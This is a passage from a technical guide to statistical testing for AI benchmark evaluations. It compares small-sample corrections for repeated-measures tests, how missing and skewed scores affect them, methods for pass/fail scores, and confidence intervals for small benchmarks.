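An analyst who does want to test a trend has an exact alternative. For example, a researcher who asks whether scores rise steadily over 12 training checkpoints, with 15 tasks as the units, can calculate a slope for each task and run an ordinary one-sample t test on the 15 slopes. For normal data, this test's error rate is 5% whatever the covariance matrix. Fitting a separate mean for each checkpoint and testing the linear contrast gives the same result. The exact test omits the adjustment for z, which would add more noise than it removes in a sample this small.

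### The conditions for an exact test

The corrected omnibus test is exact for normal data if the table is complete, every condition has its own mean, all units share one covariance matrix, and n is at least m + 2. The software must also handle the special cases of the formulas correctly. The result extends to two groups of units, such as web tasks and database tasks, if each group has its own set of means. The null hypothesis is then that the differences between models are the same in both groups.

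Skene studied this two-group design in a doctoral thesis, *The Analysis of Very Small Samples of Repeated Measurements* (2008), supervised by Kenward, one of the correction's two inventors. Skene simulated 1,000 datasets for each of seven covariance matrices, with five subjects per group and five measurements per subject, and tested whether the groups changed differently over time. The F test with the usual residual degrees of freedom gave false positives in 29% to 32% of datasets. With the Kenward-Roger correction, the rate was 4.5% to 5.8%, which is within simulation error of 5%.

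With three or more groups and more than two conditions, the statistic that the correction uses no longer follows an F distribution exactly, even after scaling, so the corrected test is only approximate, though it can still work well. Oberfeld and Franke describe simulations by Gomez, Schaalje and Fellingham (2005) with three groups, three to five measurements and 9 to 15 subjects in total. When the groups were equal in size and had the same covariance matrix, the corrected test kept its nominal error rate for all but one type of covariance structure, provided the analyst fitted the correct structure. Haverkamp and Beauducel cite a 2009 study of grouped designs by Arnau, Bono and Vallejo, with groups as small as five, in which Satterthwaite's method gave too many false positives and Kenward-Roger was more reliable.

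### Missing scores

Missing scores are a main reason to use a mixed model instead of Hotelling's test, but they also make the corrected test approximate. Skene repeated the ten-subject simulation with one subject in each group dropping out at a random time after the first measurement, which removed at most 8 of the 50 scores. For six of the seven covariance matrices, the corrected unstructured model's error rate rose to between 7.3% and 8.9%. When a third subject dropped out, the error rate rose to around 15%, and the model failed to converge more often.

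An evaluation of five models on ten tasks could easily lose this many scores to crashed runs. Suppose each of two tasks has lost one score. If the crashes are unrelated to the scores, the analyst can drop both tasks and run the exact test on the remaining eight. This discards eight valid scores and reduces the denominator degrees of freedom from 6 to 4, so rerunning the crashed attempts is much better where possible. If crashes are more likely on hard tasks, dropping the affected tasks also changes which tasks the result applies to.

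The correction has a different weakness when the chance of a missing score depends on earlier scores. Tang simulated 40,000 clinical trials of an ineffective treatment for each setting. All patients attended the first visit, but about half missed the second. Patients with low scores at the first visit were more likely to miss the second visit in one arm, and patients with high scores were more likely to miss it in the other. Both patterns meet the "missing at random" assumption.

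The false positive rate depended on how strongly the first score affected attendance:

| Effect of first score on attendance | Kenward-Roger, 50 patients | Kenward-Roger, 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Moderate | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Strong | 7.6% | At least 7.4% |

The model adjusts the treatment effect at the second visit for how the returning patients differed from the full sample at the first visit. If attendance is random, they differ only by chance, so an error in the size of the adjustment matters little. If the arms lose different kinds of patients, the difference is systematic, but the Kenward-Roger formulas assume that it averages out to zero.

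Tang proposes a standard error that uses the observed gap. With it, the error rate for 50 patients and a strong effect was 5.2%. Multiple imputation, which fills in the missing scores many times and combines the results, gave 5.0%. The problem can be small in practice. In a real antidepressant trial where 43 of 172 patients had missing scores, the Kenward-Roger variance for the usual model was within 0.1% of Tang's.

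The same pattern could arise in an AI evaluation if evaluators used first-run scores to choose which tasks to rerun, with a different rule for each model. For example, a developer might rerun its own model on the tasks where it did badly and a competitor's model on the tasks where that model did well. Choosing the tasks to rerun before seeing any scores avoids the problem.

### Complete data can still be a problem

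The largest failure in Skene's simulations occurred with complete data. Ten subjects each received five treatments over five periods, in different orders. The model had an effect for each treatment and each period, and an unstructured covariance for the five periods. The corrected test of whether the treatments differed gave false positives in 65% to 71% of datasets. Without the correction, the rate was at least 90%.

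Every subject had all five scores, but the treatment in any one period varied from subject to subject. The estimated treatment effects therefore depend on how the model weights the periods and are not simple column averages. Those weights depend on 15 variances and covariances, which the software had to estimate from only ten subjects. The trend test has the same weakness because it also requires the estimated covariance matrix to calculate both the effect and its standard error.

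A user study in which ten people try five AI assistants in different orders would have this design. An evaluation that runs every AI model on every task usually does not, because its columns are the AI models themselves. The problem can still arise if the analyst adds a predictor that varies within a row, such as the version of the test software used for each run. A predictor with one value per task, such as the task's length, does not cause it if the statistical model allows the predictor a separate effect in each column, though each such predictor uses up one degree of freedom.

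In the same crossover simulations, models with few covariance parameters did much better. When Skene fitted the true structure and it had only one or two parameters, the corrected error rate was between 2.4% and 5.4%. However, an analyst with real data does not know the true structure.

### Letting the data choose the covariance structure

Analysts often fit several covariance structures and keep the one with the best value of the Akaike information criterion (AIC) or the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters more heavily in all but the smallest samples. In small samples, both criteria choose the unstructured matrix too often. Skene recorded how often this happened when the true structure was compound symmetry:

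| Design | AIC chose unstructured | BIC chose unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| 16 subjects, complete | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| 10 subjects, complete | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| 10 subjects, two dropouts | 24.6% | 14.4% |
| 10 subjects, crossover | 32.3% | 23.3% |

The criteria were therefore most likely to choose the unstructured matrix in the designs where its corrected test was least reliable. A likelihood ratio test with a nominal error rate of 5% was no better. It rejected compound symmetry in favour of an unstructured matrix in 23% of the complete ten-subject datasets and 47% of the crossover datasets.

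The choice of covariance structure also affects the test of the means. Oberfeld and Franke report that when Gomez and colleagues selected the structure by AIC or BIC, several error rates were too high despite the Kenward-Roger correction. In Oberfeld and Franke's own simulations with normal data, selection worked reasonably well overall but gave some inflated rates with four conditions and fewer than ten people. The correction accounts for uncertainty in the parameters of the chosen structure but not in the choice itself, so it does not compensate when the selected structure happens to give small standard errors in a particular sample.

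A middle option allows each condition its own variance but assumes the same correlation between all pairs, so it requires only m + 1 parameters. Oberfeld and Franke advise against it because its corrected test often gave too few false positives in small samples and sometimes too many in larger ones. For a complete table with at least m + 2 units, choosing the unstructured matrix before seeing the data keeps the error rate at 5% and avoids the selection problem.

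### Skewed scores

Hotelling's test is exact only for normal data, and the Kenward-Roger correction also assumes normality. But many measurements are far from normal. Completion times and costs, for instance, tend to have many small values and a few very large ones.

Oberfeld and Franke simulated two skewed distributions. One was chi-squared with two degrees of freedom, in which the smallest values are the most common. The other was a strongly skewed log-normal, which they chose as an extreme version of the reaction times found in psychology. No method they tested kept its error rate within Bradley's limits across all their settings.

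Whether the tests gave too many or too few false positives depended on the covariance matrix. With chi-squared data and compound symmetry, they tended to give too few. When the conditions had unequal variances and sphericity failed, Hotelling's test and the corrected unstructured model often gave too many, even with 50 to 100 people. With log-normal data, the tests mostly gave too few, although some rates were too high with 70 or 100 people.

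Unequal variances matter because the tests use differences between conditions. If models A and B have equally skewed and equally variable times, the skew largely cancels in A minus B. If A's times vary much more than B's, the difference is nearly as skewed as A's times. A small sample may then miss the rare tasks on which A is extremely slow. If it does, A's average time is too low and the estimated standard error is too small, so A can look significantly faster when it is not. When Oberfeld and Franke ran extra simulations with equal variances, most of the excess false positives for chi-squared data disappeared.

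They recommend collecting more trials for each person and condition, at least 30 as a rule of thumb, and analysing the averages, because by the central limit theorem an average of many trials is close to normal. This reasoning applies only to random variation between trials of the same person and condition. In an AI evaluation, averaging 30 runs makes the noise around a model's expected time on one task close to normal, but it does not change how expected times are distributed across tasks. If model A is ten times slower than model B on 2 of 20 tasks, the differences between them remain skewed however many runs are averaged.

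Taking logarithms can help with completion times, and Oberfeld and Franke call it the obvious choice for log-normal data. But it also changes the claim being tested, because a test on log times compares the models by the ratios of their times. A model that is slightly faster on most tasks and far slower on a few can have a lower average log time but a higher total time. The analyst should decide which comparison matters before looking at the results.

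### The cost in statistical power

Where the correction does restore the 5% rate, it does so by demanding much stronger evidence. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. Skene compared the power of the corrected unstructured model with that of a corrected model that used the true covariance structure. The true structure here was compound symmetry, and one group's scores rose steadily relative to the other's:

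| Design | Unstructured | True structure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 subjects, complete | 75% | 90% |
| 10 subjects, complete | 75% | 99% |
| 10 subjects, two dropouts | 63% | 95% |

Skene set the size of the difference separately for the larger study, so the loss of power is the gap between the models within each row. With ten subjects, an analyst who knew the true structure would have missed the difference about 1 time in 70, while one who used the unstructured matrix would have missed it 1 time in 4. In the last row, the unstructured model had less power even though its error rate was above 5%, and a raised error rate makes any test more likely to report a difference.

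The loss of power grows as the number of units approaches the number of conditions. For an omnibus test of five models with normal scores to reach 80% power, the true differences between the models must be larger when the covariance matrix is estimated than when it is known. For the same number of tasks, they must be about 5% larger with 50 tasks, a third larger with 12, and more than twice as large with 7. A non-significant result from five models and seven tasks is therefore very weak evidence that the models are equally good.

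Much of this loss of power comes from using an omnibus test. A paired comparison of two models chosen in advance has 11 degrees of freedom with 12 tasks, and its cutoff of 2.20 standard errors is only modestly above the large-sample value of 1.96. The omnibus test of five models requires estimating ten variances and covariances of differences from the same 12 tasks. An analyst who needs an omnibus test with so few tasks can gain power by estimating fewer quantities, as repeated measures ANOVA and its corrections do.

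## Correcting repeated measures ANOVA instead

Repeated measures ANOVA pools the residual variation into a single variance, so it can run with far fewer units than an unstructured model. However, it assumes sphericity. An analyst who doubts that assumption can keep the F statistic and reduce its degrees of freedom. The Greenhouse-Geisser and Huynh-Feldt corrections both do this and differ only in how they estimate the size of the reduction.

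### Box's ε

The F statistic compares the variation between the m condition averages with the residual variation. For any covariance matrix, we can find m − 1 uncorrelated contrasts, each with squared weights that sum to 1. We call their variances v₁, …, vₘ₋₁. For the earlier matrix of models A, B and C, one contrast compares A with B and has a variance of 20, and the other compares C with the average of A and B and has a variance of 73.3. Under sphericity, all the variances are equal.

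With normal data and no true differences, the sum of squares between conditions is distributed as

v₁X₁ + v₂X₂ + … + vₘ₋₁Xₘ₋₁

where each X is an independent chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. The residual sum of squares is a similar sum with the same weights, but each of its chi-squared variables has n − 1 degrees of freedom. If the weights are equal, they cancel and the ratio follows an F distribution exactly. If they are unequal, the ratio has no simple distribution.

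In 1954, Box approximated each sum by a constant times a single chi-squared variable with the same mean and variance. This gives (Σvⱼ)²/Σvⱼ² degrees of freedom for the numerator and n − 1 times as many for the denominator. The constants cancel. Box's ε expresses the result as a fraction of the usual degrees of freedom:

ε = (Σvⱼ)² / [(m − 1) Σvⱼ²]

The F statistic then approximately follows an F distribution with ε(m − 1) and ε(n − 1)(m − 1) degrees of freedom. ε is 1 under sphericity. It reaches its minimum of 1/(m − 1) when a single contrast has all the variance, which would happen if all the models but one always scored the same as each other.

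For the expected scores of models A, B and C, ε is 0.75. With 20 tasks, the degrees of freedom fall from 2 and 38 to 1.5 and 28.6, and the cutoff rises from 3.2 to 3.6. If each score also varies between runs with a variance of 200, as in the earlier example, ε rises to 0.99 with one run per task and 0.86 with ten. The correction therefore matters more when evaluators average many runs.

Even without a correction, the inflation of the ANOVA test's error rate is limited. With 12 conditions and 15 units, the true rate is about 20% when ε is at its minimum, compared with 69% for the uncorrected unstructured model.

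The minimum also provides a quick check that can make estimating ε unnecessary. Greenhouse and Geisser proposed it in 1959, and *Estimation of the Box Correction for Degrees of Freedom from Sample Data* (Huynh and Feldt, 1976) describes it. If F is below the usual cutoff, the result is not significant. If F exceeds the cutoff for 1 and n − 1 degrees of freedom, the result is significant whatever the covariance matrix. Only results between the two cutoffs require an estimate of ε. For five models and 12 tasks, the cutoffs are 2.58 and 4.84. The comparison of six language models on 1,497 questions gave F = 4.45, above the stricter cutoff of 3.85.

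### Estimating ε from the sample

The Greenhouse-Geisser estimate applies Box's formula to the sample covariance matrix. To calculate it without finding the special contrasts, the analyst takes each cell of that matrix, subtracts the averages of its row and its column, and adds the average of all the cells. If the results are cᵢⱼ, then

ε̂ = (Σᵢ cᵢᵢ)² / [(m − 1) Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ²]

This estimate tends to be too low when the true ε is near 1. Even under sphericity, when the contrasts have equal variances in the population, their sample variances always differ somewhat, so ε̂ is below 1.

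Huynh and Feldt reduced this bias by replacing the numerator and denominator with unbiased estimates of each. In terms of ε̂, their estimate is

ε̃ = [n(m − 1)ε̂ − 2] / {(m − 1)[n − 1 − (m − 1)ε̂]}

with any value above 1 set to 1. The ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased, so Huynh and Feldt checked the formula by simulation. They generated 18,000 normal datasets with five conditions for each combination of sample size and covariance matrix. The table gives the average estimates and the error rates of the corrected tests:

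| True ε | Units (n) | Average ε̂ | Average ε̃ | Greenhouse-Geisser error rate | Huynh-Feldt error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| 0.52 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| 1.00 | 20 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The Greenhouse-Geisser estimate is more accurate when ε is about 0.5 or lower, and Huynh-Feldt is more accurate when ε is 0.75 or higher. The Huynh-Feldt test stays within Bradley's limits in every row, but it is less accurate at stricter significance levels. With 10 units and an ε of 0.52, a nominal 1% test had a true error rate of 1.8%. This matters to analysts who lower the threshold to account for multiple comparisons.

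The two corrections give similar answers in larger samples. For the 90 men and nine questionnaire items, Haverkamp and Beauducel reported degrees of freedom that imply an ε̂ of 0.75 and an ε̃ of 0.81. The p-value rose from 0.120 without a correction to 0.137 with Huynh-Feldt and 0.144 with Greenhouse-Geisser.

The formula changes for designs with several groups of units. For g groups with N units in total, Huynh and Feldt replaced n with N and n − 1 with N − g. Lecoutre pointed out in 1991 that the n in the numerator should become N − g + 1 instead:

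ε̃ = [(N − g + 1)(m − 1)ε̂ − 2] / {(m − 1)[N − g − (m − 1)ε̂]}

The two versions give the same result when there is only one group. With two groups of five tasks, five models and an ε̂ of 0.6, the original formula gives 0.98 and Lecoutre's gives 0.88. The original therefore removes most of the correction in a small study with groups. An analyst can tell which version a program has used by calculating both values by hand.

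### How this differs from the Kenward-Roger correction

Kenward-Roger and Box's ε both use the estimated covariance matrix to adjust the degrees of freedom of an F test. Kenward-Roger accounts for uncertainty in estimating whichever covariance structure the analyst has chosen, while Box's ε corrects for departures from sphericity, which ANOVA assumes. An analyst who fits compound symmetry to a complete table and requests Kenward-Roger therefore gets the ordinary ANOVA test, with no protection against a failure of sphericity.

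Unlike Hotelling's T², the ANOVA statistic does not invert the estimated covariance matrix. It adds up the contrasts in their original units and divides by one pooled variance. The estimate of ε uses only sums and squares of the matrix's cells, so the analyst can calculate it even when there are fewer units than conditions.

The Huynh-Feldt correction treats ε̃ as the true ε, much as an uncorrected Wald test treats V̂ as the true V. This does far less harm because the cutoff is not very sensitive to ε. With five models and 20 tasks, halving ε from 1 to 0.5 raises the cutoff only from 2.5 to 3.2.

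The correction applies only to the omnibus test. If the analyst then compares pairs of models using the pooled variance, the standard errors are wrong whenever sphericity fails, and reducing the degrees of freedom does not fix them. For A, B and C with 20 tasks, a nominal 5% test based on the pooled variance has an error rate of about 8.5% for A minus C and 0.5% for A minus B. The ordinary paired t test avoids this problem.

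### Error rates in small samples

The Huynh-Feldt correction works well for normal data even in tiny samples. Oberfeld and Franke tested it in 204 combinations of covariance matrix, number of conditions and sample size. Its error rate was outside Bradley's limits in only four, all with 16 conditions and fewer than seven people, where it was slightly above 7.5%. It also failed in a few further simulations with equal variances but no sphericity, which had either eight conditions and four or five people, or 16 conditions and three people. The Greenhouse-Geisser test often gave too few false positives in small samples, especially under compound symmetry.

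In Haverkamp and Beauducel's first study, the Huynh-Feldt error rate was at least as close to 5% as the Greenhouse-Geisser rate in every setting. In their second, the Huynh-Feldt rate was again close to 5% whether or not sphericity held, even with only 15 people. Results from SAS and SPSS also agreed for this test, but not for the unstructured model.

Skewed data are a problem for this method too. In Oberfeld and Franke's simulations with chi-squared data, the Huynh-Feldt test gave too many false positives with four conditions and unequal variances, except in the largest samples. With eight conditions this happened only in some of the smallest samples, and with 16 the error rate was acceptable when sphericity failed. Under compound symmetry the test tended to give too few false positives. Huynh-Feldt still had the error rate closest to 5% overall for these data.

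For log-normal data, it often gave too few false positives, and Hotelling's test met Bradley's criterion more often. Oberfeld and Franke also describe simulations by Berkovits, Hancock and Nevitt with four conditions and 10 to 60 people. When the data were strongly skewed, Huynh-Feldt, Greenhouse-Geisser and Hotelling's test all met the criterion only with 60 people. Switching between these tests therefore does not solve the problem of skewed completion times or costs.

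### Why not test sphericity first?

Many analysts run Mauchly's test of sphericity and apply a correction only if the result is significant. This works badly because the test is least able to detect a violation in small samples, where the correction matters most.

With three conditions, we can calculate exactly how low ε̂ must be for Mauchly's test to reach p < 0.05 with normal data. The test statistic W, which is unrelated to the Wald statistic, is then equal to 2 − 1/ε̂, and its 5% cutoff is 0.05 raised to the power 2/(n − 2):

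| Units (n) | Mauchly's test is significant if ε̂ is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.94 |
| 1,497 | 0.996 |

If a sample of ten tasks reproduced the true covariance matrix of A, B and C exactly, ε̂ would be 0.75 and Mauchly's test would not detect the violation of sphericity. With 1,497 questions, the test would detect a violation far too small to affect the conclusions. In the questionnaire example, the test was significant at the 1% level, but correcting for the violation barely changed the p-value.

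Mauchly's test also uses the determinant of the contrasts' estimated covariance matrix, which is zero when there are fewer units than conditions. Oberfeld and Franke give a stricter minimum of m(m − 1)/2 units for m conditions, or 120 units for 16 conditions. They add that the test is sensitive to non-normal data, so a significant result may reflect skew instead of unequal variances.

Oberfeld and Franke applied the corrections to every dataset without testing sphericity first. This does little harm with Huynh-Feldt, because ε̃ is usually close to 1 when sphericity holds. In Huynh and Feldt's simulations with ten units, the corrected test's error rate under sphericity was 4.6%, so the test was only slightly too strict.

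### The modified Box correction

The Huynh-Feldt correction requires a complete table and a standard design, so it cannot handle missing scores or crossover studies, where the order of treatments varies between units. For these cases, *The analysis of very small samples of repeated measurements II* (Skene and Kenward, 2010) develops a modified Box correction that works with any linear model for the means.

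The method starts with an ordinary regression F statistic, calculated as if all N scores were independent. If the model has r parameters for the means and the analyst tests q of them, then

F = [(N − r)/q] × explained sum of squares / residual sum of squares

This statistic does not follow its usual distribution because scores from the same unit are correlated. Let B and A be the matrices that produce the explained and residual sums of squares from the scores, and let V̂ be the estimated covariance matrix of all the scores. The correction then calculates

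D = tr(BV̂BV̂)/[tr(BV̂)]² + tr(AV̂AV̂)/[tr(AV̂)]²

ν = [q(4D + 1) − 2] / (qD − 1)

λ = [(N − r)/q] × [(ν − 2)/ν] × tr(BV̂)/tr(AV̂)

and compares F/λ with an F distribution on q and ν degrees of freedom. As in the Kenward-Roger correction, λ and ν come from matching a mean and a variance, although here the analyst divides by λ instead of multiplying. V̂ affects only the reference distribution. It plays no part in estimating the means, and the method never inverts it.

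In the ten-subject crossover simulations where Skene found a Kenward-Roger error rate of at least 65%, the modified Box correction gave rates between 3.8% and 5.6%. Box's original version, which also estimates the numerator degrees of freedom, was too strict, with rates from 0.4% to 3.8%.

The method is less reliable when variances differ greatly between occasions. In the simple two-group design with ten subjects and complete data, its error rate was between 4.2% and 7.8% for six of the seven covariance matrices, but 12% for the seventh, which had extreme differences in variance. Skene argues that an analyst would normally transform such data first.

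The correction can also be computed when there are fewer units than conditions. *Modified Box Correction*, an R tutorial on the method, includes an example in which heart tissue from each of three guinea pigs was measured at seven drug concentrations. The unstructured model did not converge, so the analysis used the sample covariance matrix and gave p = 0.057 for one compound and 0.002 for the other. These p-values warrant some caution because Skene's simulations had at least ten subjects. For a complete score table this small, Oberfeld and Franke's results support Huynh-Feldt more directly.

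The modified Box correction is suitable only when missing scores are unrelated to task difficulty. It estimates the means by ordinary regression, so it does not use a task's other scores to adjust for a missing one. If model A's runs crash mainly on hard tasks, A's average will be too high.

Westgate and Burchett (2017), in *On the analysis of very small samples of Gaussian repeated measurements*, propose another method. It chooses a working correlation structure to estimate the means, but calculates standard errors from the observed residuals, with corrections for small samples, so the standard errors do not rely on the working structure being right. Skene and Kenward had found that an earlier test of this type had the correct error rate but very little power. Westgate and Burchett improve the power by selecting the structure that should give the most precise estimates. This does not help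 with a complete score table, because the estimates are then the column averages under any structure.

### Choosing a test

For a complete table with at least m + 2 units and normal data, both Hotelling's test and Huynh-Feldt control the error rate, so the choice depends on power. In Huynh and Feldt's example with five conditions under sphericity, their test had 81% power with ten units and Greenhouse-Geisser had 74%. Hotelling's test had 57% for the same true differences, even with 11 units.

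With more units, which test has more power depends more on the covariance matrix and the pattern of true differences. Suppose A, B and C are compared on 20 tasks, and A's true mean is 5 points above B's, with C's halfway between them. Hotelling's test has about 85% power, because it compares the difference between A and B with the small variance of that difference. ANOVA with the correct ε has less than 50% power, because C's much larger variation raises the pooled variance. If instead A and B have equal true means and C's is 7 points higher, ANOVA has about 80% power and Hotelling's test about 70%.

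Skene's simulations show how the balance shifts with sample size. They compared the modified Box correction with the Kenward-Roger test, which is equivalent to Hotelling's test in these complete two-group designs with five occasions:

| Covariance matrix | Subjects | Modified Box power | Kenward-Roger power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound symmetry | 10 | 98% | 75% |
| Compound symmetry | 20 | 84% | 75% |
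| Far from compound symmetry | 10 | 92% | 77% |
| Far from compound symmetry | 20 | 69% | 74% |

Skene set the size of the true difference separately for each row, so only the two powers within a row are comparable. Oberfeld and Franke cite similar findings by Algina and Keselman, whose results favour Hotelling's test over Huynh-Feldt for large samples with few conditions and ε below about 0.85. Their detailed rules cover only samples of more than m + 4 units.

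Missing scores also affect the choice of test. The Kenward-Roger test had inflated error rates when two of ten subjects dropped out, but its error rate fell to between 4.8% and 6.7% with 20 subjects, five occasions and four dropouts. In the crossover design, its error rate was still above 11% with 20 subjects, while the modified Box correction's stayed between 4.3% and 6.2%.

For roughly normal scores, these results suggest the following choices:

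| Comparison | Recommended test |
|---|---|
| Two models chosen in advance | Paired t test on the tasks that both completed, if missing scores are unrelated to performance |
| A trend over ordered conditions | One-sample t test on the slopes of the units |
| Omnibus test, complete table, n of m + 4 or less | Huynh-Feldt |
| Omnibus test, complete table, n from m + 5 to about 4m | Huynh-Feldt, unless the main interest is in small differences between closely related models |
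| Omnibus test, complete table, larger n | Hotelling's test if ε is probably below 0.85, otherwise Huynh-Feldt |
| Omnibus test, a few scores missing, n of about 4m or more | Unstructured model with Kenward-Roger |
| Omnibus test, scores missing at random times, smaller n | Modified Box correction |
| Crossover or other design where treatments change order between units | Modified Box correction |

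The boundary at 4m is a rough guide because it comes mainly from simulations with five conditions. An analyst can estimate ε from earlier results on the same benchmark, and should choose the test before seeing the new scores. Running both omnibus tests and reporting the smaller p-value can raise the false positive rate to nearly 10%.

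## Pass/fail scores and tasks that come in groups

Most AI evaluations mark each attempt as right or wrong, so if two models each attempt a task once, the difference between their scores can only be −1, 0 or 1. The paired t test, Hotelling's test and the Kenward-Roger correction all assume that data are normally distributed, which pass/fail scores are not. When two models are equally good, the t test's false positive rate is still closer to the intended level than this mismatch suggests. Having few independent groups of tasks causes more false positives than pass/fail scoring does.

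### Two models with one run per task

Only the tasks on which the models disagree carry information about which is better. Let b be the number of tasks that only A passes and c the number that only B passes. With n tasks in total, the paired t statistic is

t = (b − c)√(n − 1) / √( n(b + c) − (b − c)² )

McNemar's exact test uses the same two counts without assuming normality. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is therefore twice the chance that b + c tosses give at least as many heads as the larger of b and c, up to a maximum of 1.

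Suppose A and B disagree on 4 of 20 tasks, and A passes all four. The paired t test gives t = 2.18 and p = 0.04. The exact McNemar test treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss. The probability of four heads in four tosses is 1/16, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives p = 0.125. With fewer than six disagreements, this test can't give a p-value below 0.05.

These are the false positive rates for two equally accurate models that disagree on 30% of tasks on average:

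| Tasks (n) | Cutoff of 1.96 | Paired t test | Exact McNemar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 6.9% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |

The t test's overall false positive rate is below 5% in every row, but the rate varies with the number of disagreements. With 20 tasks, it is 12.5% when there are four disagreements and 1.6% when there are seven. McNemar's test keeps the rate below 5% for any number of disagreements, but in small samples it is so strict that it would miss most real differences.

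When two models both score near 0%, or both near 100%, they disagree on few tasks. If both pass about 95% of tasks and they disagree on 10%, the t test on 20 tasks has a false positive rate of 1.4%. A non-significant result is then weak evidence that the models are equally good, and harder tasks would help more than a different test.

With three or more models, pass/fail scores can also stop Hotelling's test from running. If two models pass exactly the same tasks, the difference between their scores has no variance in the sample, so the software cannot invert the covariance matrix.

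### When averaging repeated runs helps

Averaging k runs turns each cell into a pass rate with k + 1 possible values. A linear model is then reasonable if many tasks have intermediate pass rates and no small set of tasks accounts for most of the difference between the models. Ten runs per task, with pass rates between 20% and 80%, would usually meet both conditions.

Averaging scores over repeated runs does little for tasks that a model always passes or always fails. In the cua-speedrun study of computer-use tasks, 48 of the 50 tasks had the same result in all five runs, so their averages were still 0 or 1.

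More runs per task can even raise the false positive rate for a claim about tasks like these. Suppose A always fails and B always passes on 10% of the task population, while A's pass rate is about 11 points higher on the rest, so their overall accuracies are equal. About 12% of random samples of 20 tasks include none of the tasks that A always fails. With one run per task, noise usually keeps A's lead in such a sample from being significant. With very many runs, A leads by almost exactly 11 points on every task in the sample, so the difference is highly significant in a t test. The test's false positive rate is then about 12%.

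An analyst can check for this problem by listing the difference for each task. A few large differences in one direction and many small ones in the other are a warning sign, but the large ones will not appear if the sample missed those tasks.

### Sign-flip tests

A sign-flip test extends McNemar's idea to averaged scores. The analyst calculates the average difference between A and B, then recalculates it for every way of reversing the signs of the task differences. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the original average. With 20 tasks there are about a million sign patterns, and software can use a random sample of them.

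The sign-flip test has a false positive rate of at most 5% if differences of +x and −x are equally likely when the models are equally good. Single pass/fail runs meet this condition automatically, and the test is then identical to McNemar's. The example with 10% of tasks that A always fails violates the condition, so the sign-flip test would also give too many false positives there.

With n pairs of training runs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.25 for three pairs, 0.06 for five and 0.03 for six. For unpaired seeds, the analyst instead reassigns the runs to the two methods in every possible way. Three runs per method allow 20 assignments and a smallest two-sided p-value of 0.10, so this test cannot reach significance at the 5% level. Four runs per method allow 70 assignments, which lowers the minimum to 0.03. The t test can reach significance with three runs per method because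 it also assumes normality.

For an omnibus test of several models, the analyst can shuffle the scores within each task's row and recalculate the ANOVA F statistic after each shuffle. This treats all the models as interchangeable under the null hypothesis. If A and B are two versions of one system and C comes from another developer, the three are not interchangeable even when their accuracies are equal. The shuffled test then has much the same weakness as repeated measures ANOVA without a sphericity correction.

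### Confidence intervals for small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this interval with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets from each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy.

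With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same setup gives about 87% with 30 questions, 77% with 10 and 50% with 3. Much of the shortfall comes from datasets in which the model gets every question right or every question wrong, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. This happens in half of the datasets with three questions and 18% of those with ten.

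Resampling the questions (the bootstrap) also gave intervals that were too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single model's accuracy. The Wilson interval uses the standard error that each candidate accuracy would imply, instead of the one implied by the observed score. For an observed score of p̂, its limits are

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± (z/(2n))√( 4np̂(1 − p̂) + z² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

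with z = 1.96. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies as equally likely. After S passes in n questions, the accuracy has a Beta(S + 1, n − S + 1) distribution, and its middle 95% is the interval.

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 passed | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 passed | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% |

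The simulations favor the Bayesian interval because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees 95% coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals for a single model were too wide in small samples, but their coverage generally did not fall below that of the usual interval. The Wilson interval needs no prior and did well in the main simulation, so there is reason to replace the usual interval even without accepting Bayesian methods.

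To compare models A and B on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from a prior. They weight each combination by how well it predicts the numbers of questions passed by both models, only A, only B, and neither. Their interval is the middle 95% of the weighted differences in accuracy. In small samples, it covered the true difference much more reliably than the usual paired interval.

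That result does not show that the usual paired test produces many false positives. A false positive can occur only when the two models are equally accurate, but the simulation drew their accuracies independently, so they differed by 33 points on average. When Bowyer and colleagues set the accuracies equal, the usual paired interval and the Bayesian one had very similar coverage. For equally accurate models, the t cutoff already removes the inflation shown in the earlier table.

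Bowyer and colleagues accept that intervals based on the central limit theorem are usually sufficient when its assumptions hold. They still favor the alternatives because it is hard to tell in advance how many questions are enough, and the alternatives require almost no computation and perform no worse in large samples.

### Logistic mixed models

A logistic mixed model handles pass/fail scores directly. If p_ij is the chance that model j passes task i, the simplest version is

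log[ p_ij / (1 − p_ij) ] = μ_j + b_i

where μ_j is the ability of model j and b_i is the easiness of task i, drawn from a normal distribution. The left side is the log-odds of a pass. The software estimates the μ's and the variance of the b's, and a Wald or likelihood ratio test then compares the μ's.

The likelihood averages over every possible value of each b_i, and this average has no closed form. Most programs approximate it numerically, but that approach has no exact equivalent of REML. Restricted pseudo-likelihood instead repeatedly replaces the logistic model with a linear approximation and fits that by REML. SAS can apply the Kenward-Roger correction to that fit.

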